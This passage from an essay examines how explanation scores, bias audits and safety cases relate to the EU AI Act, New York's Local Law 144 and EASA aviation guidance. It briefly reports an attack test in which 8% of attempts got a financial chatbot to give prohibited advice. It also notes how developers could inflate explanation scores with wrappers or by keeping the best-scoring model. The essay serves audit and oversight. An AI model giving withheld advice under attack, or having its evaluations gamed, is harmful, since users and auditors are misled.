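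The words "actually applied" effectively require an explanation to be faithful, so a plausible but false one would fail. But the court also rejected a copy of the algorithm, which is as faithful as an explanation can be. The particular customer must therefore also be able to use the explanation, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

The court's suggestion about different data also favours some explanations over others. The invented lender, for example, refuses anyone with a default on file at either of two credit agencies. SHAP attributes the output partly to each agency's report, so an applicant might spend weeks correcting one report for no benefit. An explanation in the form the court suggests would show that correcting one report changes nothing and that correcting both lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.2.

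A good explanation doesn't make the decision lawful. The postcode lender could write, "You live in this district, and we would have accepted you if you lived anywhere else." This explanation is faithful and clear, and it gives the applicant what they need to file a discrimination complaint. The lender could meet its duty to explain the refusal and still lose a discrimination case over it.

The court ruled that a company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake.

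The judgment interprets the GDPR, so it doesn't settle how courts will read Article 86, but it is the best available guide. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so many fully automated refusals fall under the GDPR instead. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output.

### Rating SHAP and its rivals against the articles

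In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to turn the Act into a scoring system. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and sparsity (using few features). ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature on each method.

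A legal expert among them decided which properties each article requires. Each required property gets a weight λ of 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required. The properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each category that an article requires, the category score is

*w* = (sum of λ × rating) / (sum of λ)

with ratings rescaled so that 5 becomes 1. The compliance score is the average of the category scores. It drops to zero if the method gives the wrong kind of explanation for the article, for example if it describes only the whole model when Article 86 requires reasons for one decision.

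For Article 86, SHAP gets 5 on both required faithfulness properties, so that category scores 1. It gets 4 on both robustness properties, which gives 0.8, and 3 on sparsity, which gives 0.6. The average of the three category scores is 0.8.

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
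| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's answer. RuleSHAP builds a set of such rules using SHAP. PDP plots how the average output changes with one feature. Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation.

The scores rate explanation methods rather than deployed systems, so every lender that uses SHAP gets 0.80 for Article 86, even one that refuses applicants because of their postcode. The high ratings for SHAP also assume exact calculation, but most software approximates it. One approximate version, Kernel SHAP, scored poorly on Faithfulness Estimate.

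Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under Article 86 and give Anchors the lowest possible rating for it because its explanations can change from run to run. Anchors still ranks second because the formula averages the ratings, so a perfect rating for sparsity makes up for the low one. De and colleagues' trust score has the same weakness. A separate minimum for each mandatory property would have excluded Anchors.

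The middle of the ranking is also fragile. By the paper's own formula, RuleSHAP ties for third place under Article 86 with two other methods, CEM and DiCE, and all three are only 0.01 behind Anchors. If the researchers had rated Anchors 4 for sparsity instead of 5, it would have dropped from second to fifth. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the leading methods stayed the same, but they didn't vary the 1-to-5 ratings, which are more subjective.

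Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores aren't proof of legal compliance, but they also say the scores can be read as "a percentage of regulatory alignment", which invites readers to treat them as proof. The property requirements are themselves an interpretation, since Article 86 mentions neither stability nor sparsity. The researchers leave it to future work to find out whether legal and technical experts think the scores track the law's requirements in real systems.

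The ranking can help an engineer choose which methods to try first. It also shows that different articles of the Act require different explanations, because a method that explains a single refusal may be useless for documenting a whole model.

### A threshold that the provider declares

Paul and Nandy's framework scores the system itself. It contains 43 pass/fail checks that run in the release pipeline, each linked to an article of the Act. The law asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and software can't test for that without a number. The framework therefore makes the provider declare a number and record the reasons for it:

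τ = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

The claimed level is the robustness the provider states in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the provider will let robustness fall below that level. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, in future, a harmonised standard.

Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, tolerates a loss of three percentage points and uses a floor of 90%. The threshold is 92%, so a new version that resists 91% fails. If the provider had claimed only 85%, the threshold would have been the floor of 90%, and the same version would have passed. A provider can therefore make the test easier by claiming less, and only the floor limits how low the threshold can go.

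Paul and Nandy tested the framework on two systems, one of which was a chatbot that gave regulated financial advice and answered 12,000 questions a day. The automated checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged. In one attack test, 8% of 200 attempts got the chatbot to give prohibited advice. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms the checks raised.

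A declared number can still be ambiguous. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 answers a day, which under the framework was far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers are enough. If it means estimating the rate of bad answers to within five percentage points, the staff could need about 380. The paper doesn't define "detect", so an assessor would need the formula as well as the percentages.

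Paul and Nandy apply their threshold only to robustness and leave the explanation of variable outputs under Article 13 to future work. A provider could easily apply the same formula to explanations, because it can measure their faithfulness, state the result and tolerate a small loss. But it would have no good basis for setting the minimum score, because no benchmark establishes what level of faithfulness is acceptable, and changing the baseline can reverse which explanation scores higher.

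Without a minimum score, the check only compares the system with the provider's own claim. The postcode lender could claim a faithfulness of 1 with a tolerated loss of 0.05, and it would pass every check at the resulting threshold of 0.95 because its explanations would stay perfectly faithful. The check would help detect explanations that had deteriorated after an update, much like Pathak's debt score.

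A low explanation score is harder to interpret than a successful attack on the chatbot. A successful attack means the system has given advice it was supposed to withhold, so a lower success rate is an improvement in itself. A low explanation score may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the test used an unsuitable baseline, or that the model relies on two overlapping sources. Someone has to find out which before blocking a release.

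The practice of declaring and recording each choice carries over much better than the formula. If a lender had to write down its metric, baseline and reasons before testing, an authority could challenge them.

### Explanation reviews at BNP Paribas

In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses in its responsible-AI work. The dashboard builds on COMPL-AI, an independent project that translated the EU AI Act into 18 technical requirements for language models. Public benchmarks can score 12 of them. Explainability isn't one of the 12, because it has no agreed technical definition.

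The dashboard sends explainability to a review queue, where named reviewers assess it against written criteria. It marks the result as a human attestation so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement. The reviewers are answerable for their judgement and can take the intended users into account. But the paper doesn't test the queue, so it is unknown whether two reviewers would reach the same verdict or whether either would notice that a model relies on postcodes.

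Readers can easily take the dashboard's headline figure, the Trust Factor, to measure more than it does. It combines four requirements into a score from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 66.4. Of those points, 20 came from a substitute robustness check that gave all four tested models a perfect score. Another 14.6 came from a privacy scan of artificial documents, which didn't involve the model. More than half of Llama's total would therefore have been the same for any of the four models.

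The dashboard labels substitute checks because a reviewer at the bank once mistook one for the real test. It also lets readers open each score to see its tests and a sample answer. Before the bank had this feature, a reviewer asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, and someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten answers behind the score.

In one study, ten people answered questions about an evaluation, first from the raw files and then from the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 to 42 out of 60, though some of that gain may be from practice, since everyone used the raw files first. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff who would use the dashboard. Participants did worse with the dashboard when asked how many tests had been run. Seven could count them from the files, but only three could from the dashboard, which grouped the tests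 under each requirement.

Quériaux and colleagues call the scores technical proxies, not legal conclusions, and describe the pass bands as the bank's policy choices. None of the four evaluations in the paper contributed to a release decision.

### Whether a score could settle compliance

Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that compliance needs reliable explanation metrics. Auditors currently have no agreed measure of quality, so in effect any explanation is acceptable. With objective criteria, a firm could show that it meets the transparency rules and an auditor could check the claim. They warn that without such criteria, explainability may become a formality.

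A provider can put a LIME chart in its technical file even if running LIME again on the same prediction would produce a different chart. A failed stability test would give an assessor a specific reason to ask for a better explanation.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that current metrics aren't good enough, and cite Wickstrøm and colleagues' work on how testers can manipulate results by changing the settings. They want core metrics that resist such manipulation, additional ones for fields such as medicine and finance, and expert judgement alongside both. Their proposal is more cautious than setting a single pass mark for every system.

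Better metrics still couldn't determine whether an explanation is "clear and meaningful", because that depends on who receives it. A credit analyst may understand a SHAP chart that a refused applicant can't. The chart's faithfulness score is the same for both readers, but the chart might satisfy Article 13, which protects the deployer, and fail Article 86, which protects the applicant. A score also can't determine whether a trade secret outweighs an applicant's rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union left that decision to authorities and courts.

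A defender of thresholds could reply that the law often replaces a judgement with a number. With drink-driving limits, for example, courts don't have to decide whether each driver was impaired. Lawmakers could also set a threshold for explanation scores, and a score above it would then legally count as compliance.

It is fair to compare a legal threshold for explanation scores to a drink-driving limit, but drink-driving limits rest on evidence that crashes become more likely as blood alcohol rises, and the driver doesn't choose the breathalyser. To get similar evidence, researchers could give refused applicants explanations with different scores, include some refusals based on errors, and count how many applicants found the error and successfully challenged it. If higher scores reliably led to more successful challenges, a legal threshold would be reasonable, provided that someone other than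 the provider chose the test. Sovrano and colleagues, Paul and Nandy, and Quériaux and colleagues offer no such evidence, and all say their scores don't replace a legal judgement.

A score can still be useful evidence for part of each duty.

| Duty | What an explanation score can document | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | How closely the explanations matched this version of the model, under stated settings | Whether the model's reasons are acceptable |
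| Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Cases where the explanations are unstable or misleading | Whether deployers understand the warning |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether the explanations shown to staff reflect the model | Whether staff notice errors and overrule the system |
| Explanation to the person affected (Article 86) | Whether the stated reasons are the ones the model used | Whether the person can understand and contest the decision |

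For any of these uses, the file should record the full test settings so an authority can repeat the measurement. This matters most for Annex III systems other than biometrics, where the provider usually chooses the test, runs it and decides whether the result is good enough.

The file should also contain a sample of the explanations themselves, so that an equality body investigating the postcode lender could see what its model relied on.

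## Hiring audits in New York and aircraft certification in Europe

New York City already makes the use of some AI depend on calculating a number. Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or filters people for hiring or promotion, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

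New York's law shows what happens when a city writes a single metric into law and leaves employers to apply it. The metric concerns bias, so the law can't show how well explanation scores work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is taking almost the opposite approach. It wants explanations from AI systems, but it sets no minimum score for them in its guidance and asks for separate evidence on data, training, testing and operation.

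### Calculating an impact ratio

The number is the impact ratio, which the city's rules define as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 72 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median.

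Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The hypothetical results below show why the combined figures are useful.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men of ethnicity A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Women of ethnicity A | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Men of ethnicity B | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women of ethnicity B | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |

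The tool selects 35% of men, 35% of women and 35% of each ethnic group, so every ratio by sex alone or ethnicity alone is 1.

Local Law 144 requires employers only to have a tool's impact ratios measured and published, and sets no minimum ratio. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city didn't make that a pass mark. Under the law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected candidate's lawyer could use the published figure. Fines for skipping the measurement or publication start at up to $500 and rise to at most $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counted separately.

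A pass mark of 0.8 would also have problems. In the example with 400 men and 300 women, the measured ratio of 0.80 is compatible with a true ratio from about 0.62 to 1.03. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1 but be useless to the employer. The required ratios also leave out age and disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the choice of demographic groups and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, which sells bias audits, and ran into these problems while building software to automate the audits.

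The choice of data can change the result even when everyone follows the formula. Employers often use the same vendor's tool, and the rules let an audit pool their records. Suppose the tool selects 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women at one firm, a ratio of 0.5, and 900 of 3,000 men and 900 of 3,000 women at the vendor's other customers. The pooled rates are about 31% and 30%, so the firm can publish a ratio of 0.95. An auditor can also leave out data from certain periods. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law doesn't restrict such exclusions but requires their disclosure.

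Still, the impact ratio measures something closer to a real harm than an explanation score does. The lender that refuses everyone in one district and approves everyone else has perfectly faithful explanations. If 60% of one ethnic group and 10% of another live in that district, the lender approves 40% of the first group and 90% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.44, which would give an auditor reason to investigate the model. The explanation would then help the auditor identify the postcode as the cause, which the ratio alone wouldn't reveal.

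### 391 employers and 18 published audits

Early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Those counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give the software's output and an interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit. When a report is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the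 law. Wright and colleagues named this situation "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. In the second case, the published ratios are weak evidence about the tools in use. A regulator can learn from pass rates only if it can also see the failures, and here employers could keep them hidden.

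These findings cover the law's first months, and a later assessment suggests that enforcement did little to change the situation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

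According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. The Comptroller doesn't decide whether a company broke the law, and one company could account for several instances. Still, the two public bodies reached very different counts, even though the law's formula fits on one line.

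Part of the problem was that the department relied on employers to disclose their use of AI. It struggled to spot violations when they hadn't done so or hadn't posted an audit, according to a summary of the review reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Candidates often didn't know that software was screening them, so they had no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

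A law requiring a minimum explanation score would also depend on employers admitting that the rule covers them and on an agency able to check compliance. Checking would be harder than it is for an impact ratio, which an inspector can recompute from a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes. To recompute a faithfulness score, the inspector would need the model, the explanation software, the test data and every setting, including the baseline.

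### What auditors can see and who pays them

An auditor can calculate impact ratios from an employer's past decisions without using or inspecting the software, but can't tell from the ratios why the groups differ or whether next year's version will behave the same way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the New York law to illustrate how such rules leave the auditor, or whoever sets the standards, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

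Internal audits avoid the access problem. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed a process for internal auditors to follow before a product's release, drawing on practice in aerospace, medicine and finance. The auditors define the audit's scope and work out who the product could affect. They then collect design documents, test the system, weigh the results and plan fixes for any problems. Each stage produces documents, so a later reviewer can see what the team knew when it approved the release.

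Internal auditors can see early designs and recommend against a launch before the product harms anyone. But the company that pays them may want to release the product quickly. It can also keep an unfavourable internal report private, which is one reason to bring in outside auditors.

Outside auditors often get much less access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that submitting inputs and reading the outputs isn't enough. They want auditors to have "white-box" access to a model's parameters and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Companies worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues think measures such as having auditors work on secure premises can reduce that risk.

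An auditor's access also determines which ways of inflating an explanation score they can catch. Black-box access can expose a crude wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built, but a subtler one may require white-box access. Only outside-the-box access would reveal that a developer had trained 30 credit models and kept the one with the best score, because the evidence is in the training records.

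Even an auditor with access may not report what it finds. The New York rules exclude auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for finding problems may struggle to attract clients. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of the main findings and, potentially, accreditation for auditors.

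Those recommendations work best together. Accreditation without a standard would certify people who each choose their own methods, such as different baselines for the same removal test.

Lawmakers have begun to propose rules for the auditors themselves. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and allow people to report misconduct by them. Canada's financial regulator has taken a different approach in Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027. The regulator expects banks and insurers to rate the risk of each model they use, including AI models, and to match their scrutiny to that risk. It also expects people independent of the developers to review the models. The postcode lender would therefore need someone outside the modelling team to assess whether the model was fit for its purpose, a broader question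 than whether its explanations cleared a threshold.

### Certifying a company and certifying a product

A certificate can cover how an organisation works or a product it makes, and buyers can easily confuse the two. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from late 2023, covers how an organisation works. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. An outside certifier checks, for example, whether the organisation assesses risks, assigns people to deal with them and corrects its failures.

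A lender could hold such a certificate and set an internal rule that its explanations must score at least 0.8 for faithfulness. The certifier could confirm that staff run the test, record the result and respond when a model falls short. That check would not establish that 0.8 is the right threshold or that any particular credit model is fair. A good certifier might still notice that the lender's assessments never considered discrimination by district, so the certificate has some value as evidence. It makes careful work more likely, but it doesn't show how a given product turned out.

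Some specifications give more detailed guidance on explanations. BSI, the British standards body, has launched one that complements ISO/IEC 42001 and is intended to help people understand and scrutinise AI decisions. Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) is the Danish edition of an international specification that describes methods for meeting different people's needs for explanation. A catalogue of methods helps an engineer choose one, but that choice does not show that the finished product has passed a test.

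Before approving an airliner's design, aircraft regulators require the applicant to produce evidence about the design itself. EASA also sets requirements for organisations, but a company that meets them still has to provide that evidence.

### Explanations for engineers, pilots and investigators

EASA's most detailed account of what it expects from AI explanations is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second edition dates from March 2024. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them under their full oversight. The paper is for companies preparing to seek approval, and EASA says its guidance isn't definitive.

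The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Four groups need that information: the system's developers, the people who approve it, users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and those who analyse it afterwards, such as accident investigators. The 19 explainability objectives divide roughly as follows.

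| Purpose | Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform engineers, regulators and investigators | EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Identify who needs explanations and why, and document the methods chosen |
| Show when the output may be unreliable | EXP-04 to EXP-08 | Indicate confidence, monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits, and record the results |
| Reconstruct events | EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour later |
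| Help users judge the output | EXP-10 to EXP-17 | Give explanations that are clear, relevant, valid, well timed and suitably detailed |
| Help users respond to problems | EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Provide training and instructions, and warn users about unsafe operating conditions |

None of the 19 sets a minimum explanation score. They also cover much more than attributions. A crash-resistant data recorder counts towards explainability because investigators can't explain an accident without knowing what the system received and what it did. A monitor that detects when the aircraft has flown into conditions the model wasn't trained for also counts.

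EXP-12 comes closest to requiring evidence that people can catch errors. Under this objective, the explanation should let its reader assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. To show this, an applicant would need to test pilots or controllers in a realistic setting, with some wrong outputs mixed in. The heatmaps that Jabbour and colleagues gave to hospital clinicians would probably not have met this objective, however faithful they were.

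Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure the validity of each explanation relevant to the user's task. A faithfulness score could be evidence of that validity. The concept paper suggests ways to satisfy many of its other objectives but none for this one, so an applicant would have to propose a test and persuade EASA that it worked.

Timing can matter as much as accuracy. If an AI system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a pilot may have no use for a real-time explanation, and EASA allows it to come afterwards. A long explanation may improve understanding on a quiet stretch of the flight and get in the way during a difficult landing, but its faithfulness score would be the same in both situations.

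The amount of explanation needed also depends on how much the AI does. EASA expects no new explainability requirements for users of systems that only improve the information a pilot already gets. Users need more explanation as the system begins to advise and act. A fully autonomous aircraft has no pilot, so explanations for users are no longer needed. Engineers and investigators still need explanations, and arguably need them more, because nobody in the cockpit can notice that something is wrong.

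### Evidence on data, training, testing and operation

EASA requires evidence that a system works and doesn't accept explanations as a substitute. The concept paper treats "learning assurance" as a prerequisite and describes explainability as impractical without it. Learning assurance is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. Checking explanations first in a release decision would reverse EASA's order.

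Under the DO-178C standard for ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint, explains that this doesn't work for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data and learned parameters, which no requirements document specifies. An engineer can't, for example, trace a requirement to recognise a runway to a particular line of code.

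EASA therefore asks for other evidence. Its objectives cover how data is collected, labelled, prepared and split into separate training and test sets. They also cover the training process, the tests of the trained model, and the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identifies three demands as especially important: limits on how much worse the model may do on new data than in testing, checks against a formal specification, and evidence that the model stays stable across all its intended conditions, including rare ones.

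Covering all those conditions is hard. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, dividing the range of operating conditions into small blocks and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Splitting three conditions, such as altitude, speed and visibility, into ten bands each gives 1,000 blocks. Ten conditions give 10 billion, most of which will never contain a test flight.

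For some models, engineers can prove that a property holds instead of testing a sample of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, to check ten properties of early networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Such a proof covers every input in a defined range, including those no tester would think to try. But engineers can only prove properties they can write as formulas, and "finds the runway" is much harder to write that way than "advises a turn if another aircraft is close and dead ahead".

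*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about the neural network inside it. EASA seems aware that the methods are immature. It says in its concept paper that it will initially accept no AI components at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or seriously dangerous. EASA therefore restricts use where evidence is weak. Pathak's framework can also limit what the fraud detector may decide, but only after its score has deteriorated.

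If a company moves an approved model to a new processor, EASA expects it to revisit the objectives for implementation, monitoring and recording. If it uses the model for a new purpose, nearly all the objectives apply again. The company would presumably also have to reassess any explanation test it relied on for approval, since a heatmap method validated on one camera may behave differently on another.

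EASA is still developing its rules for AI. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that this general framework classifies systems by how much authority they have, and that a second proposal will connect it to existing aviation rules. The framework's elements include explainability, technical robustness and risk mitigation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third edition of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation and AI that learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August.

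In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions that a regulator might put to an applicant. They cover the system's purpose and limits, how the applicant selected and labelled its data, whether the tests included abnormal conditions, how the applicant will detect declining performance in service, and whether the human role is realistic. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough. An explanation score could help answer a few of these questions but is irrelevant to the rest.

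The same paper has a sensible rule for software tools that support safety work. If somebody fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If people rely on the output unchecked, the tool needs scrutiny that matches the risk. By that reasoning, a program that calculates explanation scores might need no approval when it helps engineers choose which heatmaps to study. Once its score is used to decide whether an aircraft system goes into service, the regulator has to examine the program too.

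### An explanation score inside a safety case

*Explainable AI (2026)*, a preprint about machine learning in science, proposes a larger role for explanations, as a pathway to certification. It compares an explanation to a structural inspection because an explanation can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on coincidences in its data. Even in this proposal, explanations must agree with known physical laws, and they are one of three parts of the evidence.

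In its basic form, a safety case has a claim about safety, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument. Whoever writes one has to say what each piece of evidence is for, which makes it easier to see how much an explanation adds. The NHS standards that Gigiu wants to extend already require a safety case, and OpenAI has published guidelines on working towards safety cases for training.

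A hypothetical system finds the runway in a camera image and shows the pilot where it is. EASA's concept paper includes a real project of this type as an example, but the details and figures here are invented.

- **Claim:** In daylight and clear weather, at any of 200 approved airports, the system shows the runway in the wrong place without a warning on fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches.
- **Argument:** The system met this limit in tests at 60 of the airports. It should do equally well at the other 140, because it finds runways by their edges and painted markings, which all 200 have. In fog, snow or darkness, a monitor switches it off.
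- **Evidence from testing:** The system made no such error in 300,000 recorded approaches at the 60 airports.
- **Evidence from explanations:** Engineers studied heatmaps for 3,000 images and found that the network relied on edges and markings. The heatmaps got a high faithfulness score.
- **Evidence about the monitor:** It detected bad conditions reliably in separate tests.

The number of approaches comes from a standard calculation. If the true error rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent approaches would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. A run that long without an error therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence, provided future approaches resemble the tested ones.

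That proviso is the reason for the heatmaps. A road might run parallel to the runway at many of the 60 airports, and the network might have learned to look for the road. Such a network would pass every test and then fail at an airport where the road is missing or in a different place. Good heatmaps give the company a reason to expect the results to carry over to other airports, which more approaches at the same 60 would not.

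The faithfulness score supports a smaller point than the heatmaps do. It is evidence that the heatmaps show what the network really uses. To count even for that, it needs several assumptions:

1. The removal test uses a baseline that the network handles sensibly.
2. The score has proved able to tell true heatmaps from false ones. The company could check this by deliberately training a network to follow roads and seeing whether the score favours heatmaps that highlight the road.
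3. The network in the test is the one in the aircraft, with the same camera and processing and no wrapper.
4. The 3,000 images represent all 200 airports, including the 140 without flight tests.
5. The engineers can tell from a heatmap whether the network is using the runway's edge or something beside it.

A regulator can challenge each of these separately. The experience with clinicians and chest X-rays gives particular reason to doubt the fifth. The company could test it by adding some heatmaps from the road-following network to the ones the engineers review, without telling them.

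If one of the assumptions fails, the tests at 60 airports and the evidence about the monitor are still valid, but the company no longer has a reason to extend the result to the other 140. The regulator could approve the system for the 60 airports and ask for more flights elsewhere. Test approaches at 20 new airports, chosen for their unusual surroundings, might well be more convincing than any heatmap.

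A high faithfulness score can also count against approval. If the heatmaps had highlighted the road, a high score would have made the engineers more confident that the network was following the road, and the company would have had strong evidence that its argument was wrong.
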